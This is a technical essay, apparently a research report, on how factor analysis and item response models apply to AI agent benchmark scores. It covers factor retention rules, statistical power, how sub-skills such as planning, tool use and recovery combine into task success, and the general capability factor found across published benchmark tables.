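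The variance of a sub-score splits into three parts. With φ at 0.9, 57.6% comes from the general factor, 6.4% comes from the specific ability, and 36% is unique. With φ at 0.5, the general and specific parts are 32% each. This split is more useful than asking whether planning "exists", because it shows how much information a planning score could add to a general score.

The higher-order model restricts the loadings more than the bifactor model does. Suppose one planning score loads 0.8 on planning and another loads 0.6. In the higher-order model, general ability affects both scores only through planning, so their loadings on the general factor must keep the same 4:3 ratio, about 0.76 and 0.57. The bifactor model drops this requirement, so it can fit more patterns of correlation. According to *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, a study of human ability tests, the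 bifactor model fit better in more than 90% of comparisons, and one explanation is that the loadings were not proportional.

A bifactor model is more flexible than a higher-order model, so its better fit is weak evidence that it is correct. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,000 data sets from each of three models: a bifactor model, a higher-order model and a network in which abilities affect one another directly. The network data reproduced the pattern found in real intelligence tests, including the bifactor model's better fit. A bifactor model can therefore fit better than a higher-order one even when neither generated the data.

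A more flexible model can also predict new data less accurately. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted six structures to question-level results from more than 4,000 language models. The most elaborate, a bifactor model whose group factors could correlate, had the best RMSEA at 0.04, against 0.05 for the ordinary bifactor model. They then used the fitted models to predict answers they had held back. Correct answers received a higher predicted chance of being correct than wrong ones 95% of the time with the ordinary bifactor model and 77% with the elaborate one. They also reassigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the models, to see how much of each structure's advantage depended on the real groupings. Researchers could run the same check on agent sub-scores by shuffling the labels "planning", "tool use" and "recovery".

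An analyst can't use the six-score battery to choose between the correlated-factor, higher-order and bifactor models. With only two scores per ability, all three models imply the same 15 correlations, and the two loadings on a group factor can't be estimated unless the analyst sets them equal. Choosing between the models requires at least three sub-scores for some of the abilities.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

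Exploratory studies usually choose the number of factors with a retention rule. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single score. The scree test plots the eigenvalues in order and keeps those before the curve flattens. Parallel analysis generates many random datasets with the same dimensions as the real one and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds a cutoff, typically the 95th percentile of the corresponding random eigenvalues. This guards against keeping factors that arise by chance, since even unrelated scores produce some eigenvalues above 1 in a finite sample.

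With φ at 0.9, the battery's eigenvalues are 3.94, 0.49 and 0.49, then three of 0.36. Kaiser's rule, the scree plot and parallel analysis all indicate one factor and miss the other two. Parallel analysis misses them because the second eigenvalue in random data is somewhat above 1 on average, however many agents are tested. Testing more agents would not help, because the random eigenvalues would move towards 1 while the battery's second eigenvalue would settle at 0.49.

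Even when φ is 0.5, a correlation most people would accept as showing distinct abilities, the second eigenvalue only just reaches 1.00. For a battery of this design with m sub-scores per ability, the second eigenvalue exceeds 1 only if m(1 − φ) is greater than 1, whatever the loadings. Abilities that correlate at 0.8 would need more than five sub-scores each, and abilities that correlate at 0.9 more than ten, but few agent benchmarks have close to that many.

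One remedy is to run parallel analysis on a reduced correlation matrix, in which communalities replace the 1s on the diagonal, so that only shared variance counts. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* did this with 500 random data sets. In the battery with φ at 0.9, the second eigenvalue of the reduced matrix is 0.13. The random benchmark shrinks towards 0 as the sample grows, so this version would find the extra factors with a large enough sample. Garcia-Garzon, Abad and Garrido (2019) write in *Searching for G* that the component version tends to keep a single factor by mistake when factors correlate strongly, while the factor version can mislead when loadings fall below about 0.40. Both are less reliable with fewer than 500 respondents.

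Simulations in which the number of factors is known give a rough idea of how often each method miscounts them. Golino and Epskamp (2017), in *Exploratory graph analysis*, generated pass-or-fail answers from four factors that correlated at 0.5. With 100 respondents and five items per factor, parallel analysis found four factors in 18% of the data sets and Kaiser's rule in 3%. With ten items per factor, the figures rose to 93% and 75%. Parallel analysis also improved with more respondents and was always right with 5,000. Kaiser's rule sometimes got worse. For two factors that correlated at 0.7, with five items each, its accuracy fell from 20% with 100 respondents to zero with 1,000, most likely because the true second eigenvalue was below the cut-off and the larger samples estimated it more precisely.

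The rules can also keep too many factors. In *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021) simulated 20 scores driven by three main factors and many weak influences like those in real data. When the main factors explained 60% to 80% of each score, parallel analysis was right more than 90% of the time. When they explained 20% to 40%, it was right at most 11% of the time with continuous scores, and on average kept about two factors too many. Kaiser's rule kept too many factors in every condition and was right at most 12% of the time.

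Studies of language models have used several of these rules and reached different numbers of factors. Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. They describe eight as a workable level of detail, not the one correct number, and that caution seems right given the record of Kaiser's rule. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), parallel analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the leading component explained almost 70%, but parallel analysis supported up to three.

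The criteria can disagree about a single data set. For eight measures of safety-related behaviour, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the CFI and the factor version of parallel analysis supported three factors, the component version supported two, and no model had an RMSEA that indicated a close fit. It concludes that at least two abilities are involved, which is about as much as such evidence can support. Even when the criteria agree, the factor model may fit poorly. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues chose three factors for 29 language models after two formal methods agreed and the scree plot suggested three or four. Kearns notes that the resulting factor model had a CFI of only 0.70.

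Ilić and Gignac's data resembled the invented battery. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, and when they extracted two factors, these correlated at 0.78. They ended with a bifactor model, which they would have missed if they had stopped at parallel analysis. It had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089 after they allowed three pairs of tests to share variance that the factors didn't explain.

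Zhu's study also suggests that the rules for choosing how many factors to keep can miss structure in the scores. On 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 0.91, below both Kaiser's cut-off of 1 and the 1.57 that parallel analysis required, so both rules kept one factor. Zhu then hid one work-related benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Predictions from three factors had a lower squared error than predictions from a simple average, by 0.037 on standardised scores (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The gain is small, as the average alone explained 77% of the variance, and it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. When a rule keeps only one factor, the scores may therefore still reflect several abilities whose factors were too small to pass its threshold.

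### What fifty agents can show

The battery's correlations have been exact so far, but real correlations are estimated from a limited number of agents. The standard error of a correlation r from n agents is about (1 − r²)/√(n − 1). For r = 0.64 and n = 50, that is 0.59/7, or about 0.08. When φ is 0.9, the only evidence for separate abilities is the gap between 0.64 and 0.576, which is 0.064, less than one standard error. Two planning sub-scores could easily correlate less with each other than one of them does with a recovery sub-score, just by chance.

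A confirmatory model does better than a comparison of two correlations because it uses all 15 correlations at once. But by a standard power calculation, it has only about a one-in-four chance of rejecting the single-factor model with 50 agents. An 80% chance would take roughly 200 independent agents, and variants of the same base model are not independent. When φ is 0.5, the gap between the two correlations is 0.32, and 50 agents are more than enough for the confirmatory test, even though the battery is right at the limit for Kaiser's rule.

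Unreliable sub-scores make it even harder to tell whether the abilities are distinct. If counting too few errors or inconsistent labelling lowered the loadings from 0.8 to 0.5, scores for the same ability would correlate at 0.25, and scores for different abilities would correlate at 0.225 if the correlation between the abilities, φ, were 0.9. The gap would be only 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.13. An estimate of φ with its margin of error is therefore more informative than a count of factors. A range of 0.7 to 1 shows that the data can't settle the question, while a report of "one factor" can be mistaken for an answer.

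### A factor may not be a cause

Correlations between scores can't establish that a fitted factor is something inside the agent that produces those scores, even though the arrows in a factor model run from the factor to the scores. Kan and colleagues describe the main alternative, the mutualism theory of human intelligence, in which abilities help one another to develop. For example, a growing vocabulary helps with reasoning puzzles, and practice with the puzzles helps vocabulary. Scores on tests of these abilities then correlate positively, and a factor analysis finds a general factor, but the factor is only a summary. Kan and colleagues compare it to "general health", which sums up many facts about a body without causing any of them.

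Something similar could hold for agents, because better planning leaves fewer errors to recover from, and an agent that uses its tools well gets the information it needs to plan. Golino and Epskamp note that network models and factor models are mathematically equivalent under certain conditions, so researchers can't always choose between them by comparing fit. A planning factor that fits well would therefore not provide the causal explanation that Borsboom and colleagues require.

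Experiments can reveal more than correlations alone. Suppose developers train an agent only to handle failed tool calls, and its recovery scores go up. Its planning scores should stay the same if a common cause is the only link between the abilities, but rise if the abilities improve one another, at least on tasks where better recovery gives the agent more to plan with.

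## How sub-skills combine into success or failure on a task

The factor model adds up an agent's abilities to predict a continuous score. But most agent tasks end in a pass or a fail, and one weak skill can cause a failure even when the others are strong. Item response models can handle pass-or-fail results, and different forms of these models make different assumptions about whether a strong skill can make up for a weak one.

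### From ability to a chance of success

An item response model gives the probability that an agent passes a task, based on the agent's ability θ (theta) and the task's difficulty b. In the simplest version, this probability is σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. It passes 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 27% of the time if one unit below.

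Many studies use a second task parameter, discrimination, which *The Bit Scale* describes as the steepness of the curve. A task with high discrimination separates agents just above its difficulty from agents just below it, so discrimination is much like a loading in factor analysis. The ability θ describes the whole agent, although *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats it as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part.

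When a task draws on several abilities, the statistical model needs a rule for combining them. A compensatory model adds the weighted abilities before applying the sigmoid, which gives σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d) for two abilities, where a₁ and a₂ are the weights and d is the difficulty. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* uses this form, with separate weights for every question. A non-compensatory model calculates a probability for each ability and multiplies them, which gives σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂). *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models* (Spray, Davey and colleagues, 1990) points out that this product cannot exceed its smallest term, so the weakest ability limits the probability of success.

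Suppose both models give a 50% chance of success to an agent with average planning and average tool use (both abilities at 0). A second agent has a planning ability of 2 and a tool-use ability of −2. With equal weights, the compensatory model still predicts 50%, because the strength cancels the weakness. The non-compensatory model predicts 23% if the task is equally demanding on both skills.

### Skills an agent either has or lacks

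Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from educational testing, treat each skill as present or absent. The best known is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". It needs a table, called a Q-matrix, of which skills each task requires. A small one for agents might look like this:

| Task | Planning | Tool use | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the steps of a trip in order, without tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
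| Convert one sum of money with a given tool | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Book the trip with working tools | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Book the trip when one tool fails | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that has every skill a task requires passes with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Any other agent passes with probability g, the chance of guessing correctly or succeeding some other way. If s is 0.1 and g is 0.2 for every task, an agent that can plan and use tools but can't recover has a 90% chance of passing each of the first three tasks and a 20% chance of passing the fourth. An agent with none of the skills also has a 20% chance on the fourth, because DINA doesn't distinguish between lacking one required skill and lacking all of them.

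Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) applied DINA to language models in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, using the answers of 2,765 models to 903 competition mathematics problems. They had no Q-matrix, so they built one by grouping problems whose questions and worked solutions were similar. This gave 28 skills and assigned one to each problem. They then revised the Q-matrix using the models' answers. One problem, on finding the shortest distance from a point to a curve, had initially been assigned a skill concerning the range of functions. The revision added equation solving, which the worked solution does require.

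On average, models judged to have every skill a problem required failed about half the time, and models judged to be missing at least one succeeded about 15% of the time, so the all-or-nothing rule leaves a lot unexplained. In simulations with 30 skills, 1,000 items, and slip and guess rates of 30%, the method classified 98% of individual skills correctly but got the complete profile right for only about 60% of the simulated models. The gap between success rates with and without the required skills was slightly wider in the simulations than in the real data, so a real model's complete profile probably contains some errors.

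Tasks in the same collection may also combine skills by different rules. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle about people trading books, which requires following a sequence of events and keeping track of who holds what. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, models with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, and models with neither solved it 10% of the time. DINA would predict the same rate for all models lacking at least one skill. If each skill instead multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor, the three lower rates imply 73% for models with both, close to the observed 74%. Adding the skills' effects inside a sigmoid implies 56%.

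This is a single puzzle, chosen as an illustration, and models with both skills may also be better in other ways. On an instruction-following task from the same study, models with one of the two listed skills succeeded 97% of the time and models with both succeeded 93% of the time, so one skill was evidently enough. *Deterministic Input, Noisy Mixed Modeling for Identifying Coexisting Condensation Rules* addresses educational tests that mix different rules for how skills combine.

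### Equal averages, different success rates

Suppose a task requires planning, tool use and recovery once each, and success at each is independent of the others. One agent has a 0.95 probability of success at planning, 0.95 at tool use and 0.40 at recovery. Another has 0.767 at all three. A leaderboard that averaged their sub-scores would show a tie at 0.767. But the first agent completes 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 36% of such tasks, and the second completes 0.767³ = 45%.

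For any given average, the product is highest when the skills are equal. The same gain also raises the product most when it is made in the weakest skill. Raising the first agent's weakest skill from 0.40 to 0.45 would add 4.5 percentage points to its success rate, while raising one of the others from 0.95 to 1 would add only 1.9, though both changes would raise the average by the same amount.

### Planning as a gate, recovery as a repair

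The simple product assumes that every task calls for recovery, but an agent needs to recover only when something has gone wrong. A more realistic formula is

success = p(t + (1 − t)r)

where p is the probability that the plan is sound, t is the probability that the tool calls work the first time, and r is the probability that the agent repairs a tool error if there is one. The agent first needs a sound plan. Then either its tools work, or they fail and it recovers. The formula assumes that nothing rescues a bad plan.

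The part in brackets equals 1 − (1 − t)(1 − r), so tool use and recovery can compensate for each other, but neither can compensate for planning. If the probabilities are again 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40, the agent succeeds 40% of the time when planning is the weak skill and 92% of the time when tool use or recovery is. Sub-scores therefore don't determine a success rate unless we also know what each skill does in the task.

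Better tool use also makes recovery harder to see in the results, because there are fewer errors to repair. The table shows how much success rises when recovery improves from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Planning (p) | Tool accuracy (t) | Success with r = 0.2 | Success with r = 0.8 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 48% | 72% | 24 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 24% | 36% | 12 |
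| 0.4 | 0.95 | 38.4% | 39.6% | 1.2 |

A standard power calculation shows that a benchmark would need about 60 independent tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the 24-point gap between two agents. It would need about 4,700 per agent to have the same chance of detecting the 2.4-point gap.

Recovery matters more on long tasks. If t is the accuracy of a single call and a task takes ten calls, each of which must work or be repaired, the probability of success is p(t + (1 − t)r)¹⁰. With p at 0.8 and t at 0.95, the same improvement in recovery raises success from 53% to 72%. A benchmark of short tasks could therefore make recovery look unimportant for agents that depend on it in longer tasks.

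Some published recovery measures are closer to r than others. The recovery rate Zhu and colleagues use in ToolMaze is close to r because it doesn't require the agent to finish the task. *Bench2Robust* (2026) instead estimates how often a whole run still succeeds after a particular tool produces a particular error. That corresponds to p × r in the formula, so an agent could score badly on it because it plans poorly.

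How an agent responds to an error doesn't necessarily show how well it recovers. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) examined what five models did immediately after their first failed tool call and found only a weak association with overall accuracy. The strongest model (accuracy 0.513) retried often, as did weaker ones such as GPT-4o (0.359). The benchmark's tools were unreliable, so a lack of errors can't explain the weak association. More likely, retrying helps with some faults and wastes calls on others. When the researchers told models what was wrong with the tools, accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 points, which suggests that many failures came from not understanding the fault.

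The formula also treats the three skills as separate, although r would tend to rise with p wherever recovery involves replanning.

### Why end-to-end results are poor material for separating skills

Each of the six scores in the factor analysis example depended on one ability. Suppose instead that the six scores are success rates on six benchmarks, that every task needs planning, tool use and recovery, and that these three skills are unrelated across agents.

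When agents differ only slightly, each success rate is approximately a weighted sum of the three skills. If the weights are the same in every benchmark, all six success rates rise and fall with the same sum, and factor analysis yields one factor. Testing more agents won't separate the skills, because an agent with better planning and an agent with better tool use can have the same sum and therefore the same expected score on every benchmark.

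Factor analysis can miss separate skills even when benchmarks emphasize different ones. Suppose two benchmarks weight planning twice as heavily as each of the other skills, two do the same for tool use, and two for recovery. Without noise, success rates on a planning-heavy and a tool-heavy benchmark would correlate at (2×1 + 1×2 + 1×1)/(2² + 1² + 1²) = 5/6, or 0.83, even though the skills are uncorrelated. With as much unique variance as in the original battery, the second eigenvalue would be 0.57, so Kaiser's rule and the component version of parallel analysis would both keep only one factor.

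Extracting three factors anyway wouldn't recover the skills. An oblique rotation designed to produce few large loadings per benchmark would give each pair of benchmarks its own factor, with the factors correlated at 0.83. Each factor would be a blend of skills. The true structure, in which the three skills are uncorrelated and every benchmark loads on all of them, fits the correlations equally well, but the rotation wouldn't select it.

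When the formula treats planning as a gate, the three skills can affect success very unequally. For agents near p = 0.8, t = 0.9 and r = 0.5, a small change in planning changes the success rate by 0.95 times as much, compared with 0.40 times for tool use and 0.08 times for recovery. If the skills are independent and vary equally, planning accounts for about 84% of the resulting variance in success, tool use for 15% and recovery for less than 1%. A factor extracted from such data might look like general agent ability but contain almost no information about recovery.

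Separating the skills requires tasks that isolate them. Liu, Xu and Gu rely on a proof that their kind of method recovers the skill table and the models' profiles given enough data. The proof assumes that, for each skill, some share of the tasks requires only that skill, and that every combination of skills occurs among the models. Agent benchmarks may not meet either assumption, because a bug fix rarely needs only one skill and there may be no agents that recover well but plan badly. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that each question depends only on the ability for its own subject area. That may be reasonable for exam questions sorted by subject, but it would be hard to defend for a whole agent run.

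Each skill also needs enough tasks to be estimated reliably. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models and correlated each estimate with accuracy on the relevant questions. The abilities with weak correlations were consistently those covered by fewer than ten questions.

Researchers can also run the same task with and without a fault. If ordinary tool errors are rare, dividing the success rate with the fault by the rate without it cancels out planning and leaves approximately r. In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate of 0.49 with announced temporary faults and 0.77 without them, which gives an estimate of about 0.64 for r.

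### When a linear model is good enough

A linear model works well when agents differ only a little, because a curve is almost straight over a short distance. Suppose an analyst approximates the product of three skills with a weighted sum that is exact when all three are 0.80. For an agent at 0.85 on all three, the sum gives 60.8%, close to the true value of 61.4%. The error is larger when an agent's skills are far apart. A sum that is exact when all three skills are 0.767 gives 45% for an agent with skills of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40, which actually succeeds 36% of the time.

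The compensatory and non-compensatory forms are also harder to tell apart when abilities are strongly correlated, because few agents are then very strong in one skill and very weak in another. Spray and colleagues simulated 20-question tests of two abilities, choosing the questions' parameters so that both forms gave the same average success on each question, as nearly as possible. The share of test-takers with any given total score differed by at most 1.5 percentage points between the forms. A researcher would need at least 1,678 total scores from each form to tell them apart reliably if the abilities were uncorrelated, and 15,311 if they correlated at 0.75. Even an ideal observer who knew all the parameters could identify the form behind a single answer at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

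A model with the wrong form can still estimate the correlations between abilities accurately. *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models* (2016) simulated answers from two models in which one skill could only partly make up for another, one of them a product model. The compensatory model still estimated the correlations between factors well, and sometimes fitted the data best. It may therefore be adequate for estimating how closely planning and recovery are related, provided that the test includes questions that distinguish them.

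A good fit is therefore weak evidence that strong skills compensate for weak ones. Real data can sometimes favour one form, though, as *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports for planning questions. In simulations by Spray and colleagues, expected total scores differed most for test-takers who were low on one ability. Analysts who use a linear model for agents can look for the same problem by checking its predictions for the agents with the most uneven sub-scores.

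## The general factor in agent benchmark scores

Few agents have comparable scores for planning, tool use and recovery, but many have success rates on the same benchmarks. Researchers who look for structure in agents' abilities therefore tend to start from tables of success rates, with one column per benchmark. They repeatedly find one large component on which nearly every benchmark loads positively, and they usually call it general capability.

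### Sixteen agents on 54 benchmarks

Shi and colleagues built an unusually complete table of this kind for their Harbor project. They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from the small GPT-5-nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, in two scaffolds each. All eight ran in Terminus-2, and each also ran in its developer's own scaffold (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). Each of the resulting 16 agents attempted 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks three times, at a total cost of more than $300,000.

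The tasks include bug fixes, web research, spreadsheet work and financial analysis. The team also turned some plain question sets, such as Humanity's Last Exam, into agent tasks by letting the agent use tools and write files, so the battery covers more than most people would call agent work. Its advantage is that every agent faced the same tasks under the same rules, so the table has no gaps.

Shi and colleagues applied the logit, log(s/(1 − s)), to each score s before extracting principal components. This stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Among the eight Terminus-2 agents, which differ only in their model, the first component explained 73.7% of the variance and the first two together explained 81.9%. Across all 16 agents, the first component explained 67.1%, the second 10.1%, and each of the others less than 6%. The second component completely separated the eight agents that used their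 developer's scaffold from the eight Terminus-2 agents. They conclude that the scores have essentially two dimensions, one for the model's capability and one for the scaffold.

### What random scores would give

A table of scores for eight agents has at most seven components, because subtracting each benchmark's average removes one. Seven components explain an average of 14% of the variance each, and the largest will explain well above that even if the scores are pure noise. By a standard approximation from random-matrix theory, the first component of random scores for 8 agents on 54 benchmarks would explain about 23% of the variance, and rarely more than 28%. With 16 agents, it would explain about 14%. The observed shares of 73.7% and 67.1% are far larger, so the small number of agents accounts for only a small part of them.

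A single weak model, GPT-5-nano, may explain more of the first component's size. In Shi and colleagues' regression on the same scores, GPT-5-nano was 21 points below the next-weakest model, while the other seven models spanned 24 points. GPT-5-nano alone accounts for about 59% of the squared differences between the eight models and their average. If one model in a small sample is worse at nearly everything, the first component will be large however the others compare.

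Among the eight Terminus-2 agents, the second component explains 8.2% of the variance. If only noise remained after the first component, the second would explain about 7% on average and could reach 8% by chance. The results for these eight models therefore show no clear sign of a second ability when the scaffold is fixed, but they can't rule one out.

Ordinary parallel analysis would discard the 10.1% component in the full table, because the second component of random scores for 16 agents would explain about 12% of the variance. But that comparison treats the whole table as noise, even though the general component already explains two-thirds of the variance. If only the remaining third were noise, its largest component would explain about 5% of the total, less than the 10.1% observed.

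The complete split between the scaffolds is stronger evidence. If the scaffold made no difference, all 256 ways of assigning the two scaffold labels within each model would be equally likely. Only two of them separate the groups completely, so this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

### A small average effect with its own pattern

The regression estimates how much the choice of model and the choice of scaffold change scores, after adjusting for benchmark difficulty. The gap between the best and worst model was 45.1 points, 5.2 times the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst scaffold. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model matters more, but the ratio depends heavily on which models they included. Leaving GPT-5-nano's estimate out of the comparison cuts the model gap to 23.7 points and the ratio to 2.7.

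The regression also assumes that a scaffold changes scores by the same amount on every benchmark. Such a uniform change would be hard to distinguish from a difference between models. Gemini CLI's estimated advantage over Terminus-2 was only half a point, but the second component still separated the two scaffolds, so scaffolds probably change which benchmarks an agent does well on even when they barely change its average. Terminus-2's lack of built-in image or web tools may explain some of the pattern. But Shi and colleagues identify the component by the agents it separates, not by the benchmarks that load on it, so what it measures remains uncertain.

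Readers could easily misread this component in a table that recorded only model names. If some developers submitted results from their own scaffolds and others from a shared one, the same pattern could look like a difference in ability between models.

### How many benchmarks are redundant

To find out how much each benchmark adds, Shi and colleagues hid half of every agent's scores and predicted them from the rest. Their best method had a median error of 6.3 points, compared with 11.7 for guessing the benchmark's average. This may overstate the method's accuracy, because each model appears in the table twice, with two different scaffolds, and when one of its scores is hidden, its score in the other scaffold is often still visible.

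They also chose benchmarks one at a time, always adding the one whose ranking of the agents correlated least with those of the benchmarks already chosen. After 12 benchmarks, every remaining one had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. The count of 12 is approximate because, with 16 agents, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.13, even before accounting for the eight models the agents share.

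Some benchmarks look redundant on one test and independent on the other. BFCL, a function-calling benchmark that comes close to testing only tool use, is one of the eight easiest to predict, with a median error of 2.9 points. It is also the fourth of the 12 supposedly independent benchmarks. StrongReject, a safety test, and Reasoning Gym are on both lists too. This is probably because agents' scores on these benchmarks differ little. Any sensible guess is then within a few points of the actual score, but the ranking depends on small random differences, so it correlates weakly with other rankings.

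A low correlation may therefore reflect an imprecise score instead of a separate ability. CodePDE, which had the lowest average correlation with the other benchmarks, has only five tasks. ResearchCodeBench is a better candidate for measuring a separate ability. Scores on its 212 tasks are closely correlated, with the first component explaining 78.4% of their variance, but predictions of its scores from other benchmarks are off by a median of 22 points.

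Tasks within a benchmark also overlap. Ranking the 16 agents on just three tasks per benchmark gave an average correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking. The correlation was 0.99 for WideSearch, a web research benchmark, 0.77 for BFCL and 0.75 for the security benchmark CyberGym. However, Shi and colleagues chose the three tasks that agreed best with the full benchmark for these same agents, so three tasks chosen in advance would probably do worse for new agents.

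When Shi and colleagues analysed 5,896 separate tasks instead of 54 benchmark averages, the first component's share of the variance fell from 67.1% to 32.0%. They take this as a sign that averaging hides independent dimensions. Luck affects single-task scores more than averages, which could also explain the fall, but a rough calculation supports their reading. If everything outside the first component were luck or peculiar to single tasks, averaging about 100 tasks per benchmark would remove nearly all of it, and the first component would explain well over 90% of the variance between benchmark averages rather than 67%.

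Tasks from the same benchmark must therefore share something that tasks from other benchmarks lack. Consistent with this, the first component within a single benchmark explains 49.5% of the variance on average. The shared element could be a skill, but it could also be the answer format, the marking method or a fault that affects many of the benchmark's tasks. Harbor's own audit found such faults in some cases.

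### Larger tables with gaps

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, analysed published scores for many more models. Their table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks but has only 2,604 scores, 23.3% of the possible total. Most come from developers' own announcements, and they were obtained with different prompts, scaffolds and amounts of reasoning. The rows mostly represent models under whatever conditions were reported, so the scaffold is neither fixed nor varied systematically.

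Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores, predicted them using different numbers of factors, and got the lowest error with two. Two factors also worked best when they predicted newer models' scores from a structure learned on older ones. These results are better evidence than the share of variance explained, because a factor fitted to noise would make the predictions worse. There may still be more than two abilities that this much data can't reveal. A third factor would add 212 parameters to estimate from the same 2,604 scores, so it could be real and still increase the error.

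They also report that two components explain more than 90% of the variance in blocks of the table with no missing scores. These blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, so it has at most five components, and the first two would explain about two-thirds of the variance even if the scores were random. Their final method predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. It gives each model an overall level as well as two factor scores, so it uses three numbers per model.

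The other large analysis is *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and fills in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. The first component captured about half of the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. Filling in scores from similar models probably makes the benchmarks look more correlated than they would with complete data, and a comparison with ordinary random data doesn't correct for that.

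Subject matter separates benchmark scores only weakly. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Another passage on the same page reverses these figures, but this order fits the page's stated conclusion.) Convergent and discriminant validity would require a wider gap. Some pairs of benchmarks share only five models, and a wide range of release dates can raise the correlations.

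### Whether the second components agree

| Study | Scores analysed | First component | What the second component separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 16 agents, 54 benchmarks, no gaps | 67% | Developers' own scaffolds from Terminus-2 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 models, 133 benchmarks, 23% filled | 78–90% in small blocks without gaps | Coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics |
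| Epoch AI | Benchmarks since 2023, gaps filled with estimates | About half | Agentic tasks from vision and mathematics |

All three analyses find a general component, but their second components differ. Harbor's second component depends on running the same model in two scaffolds, and the other two datasets don't systematically include such runs.

In the other two analyses, Claude models are at one end of the second component and difficult mathematics is at the other. In Epoch AI's analysis, five Claude models score highest on this component and five OpenAI models score lowest, which is why the article calls it "Claudiness". In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's analysis, four of the top five are Claude models, and GPT-5.4 is among the bottom five.

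The two analyses disagree about agentic tasks. In Epoch AI's component, office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio are on the Claude side. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's component, two web-search benchmarks and CyberGym are at the other end, together with competition mathematics. Both results could be right, because the most heavily weighted agentic benchmarks differ between the analyses. If so, "agentic" is too broad a label for a single ability, since agents can be relatively good at operating a desktop and relatively poor at searching the web. Benchmark age might also contribute to the disagreement, because two of the five benchmarks at the mathematics end are competitions from 2026, while the coding end includes older tests.

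Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

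The evidence is weak because a single ability could account for most of the general component even if training also produced some specialisation. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual task, one that developers haven't trained for, still follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

### Why other studies find three factors, or eight

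Studies of language models outside agent work have reported anything from one factor to eight.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for choosing the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 language tasks | Hull method | Three factors |
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning | Parallel analysis, then model fit | One general factor and one narrower factor |
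| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 language tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 widely used benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor |

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* found three factors, comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which together explained 82% of the variance. The language-modelling factor is based on tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Agent benchmarks contain no such tests, so a factor analysis of their scores could not find this factor even if models differed widely in the ability.

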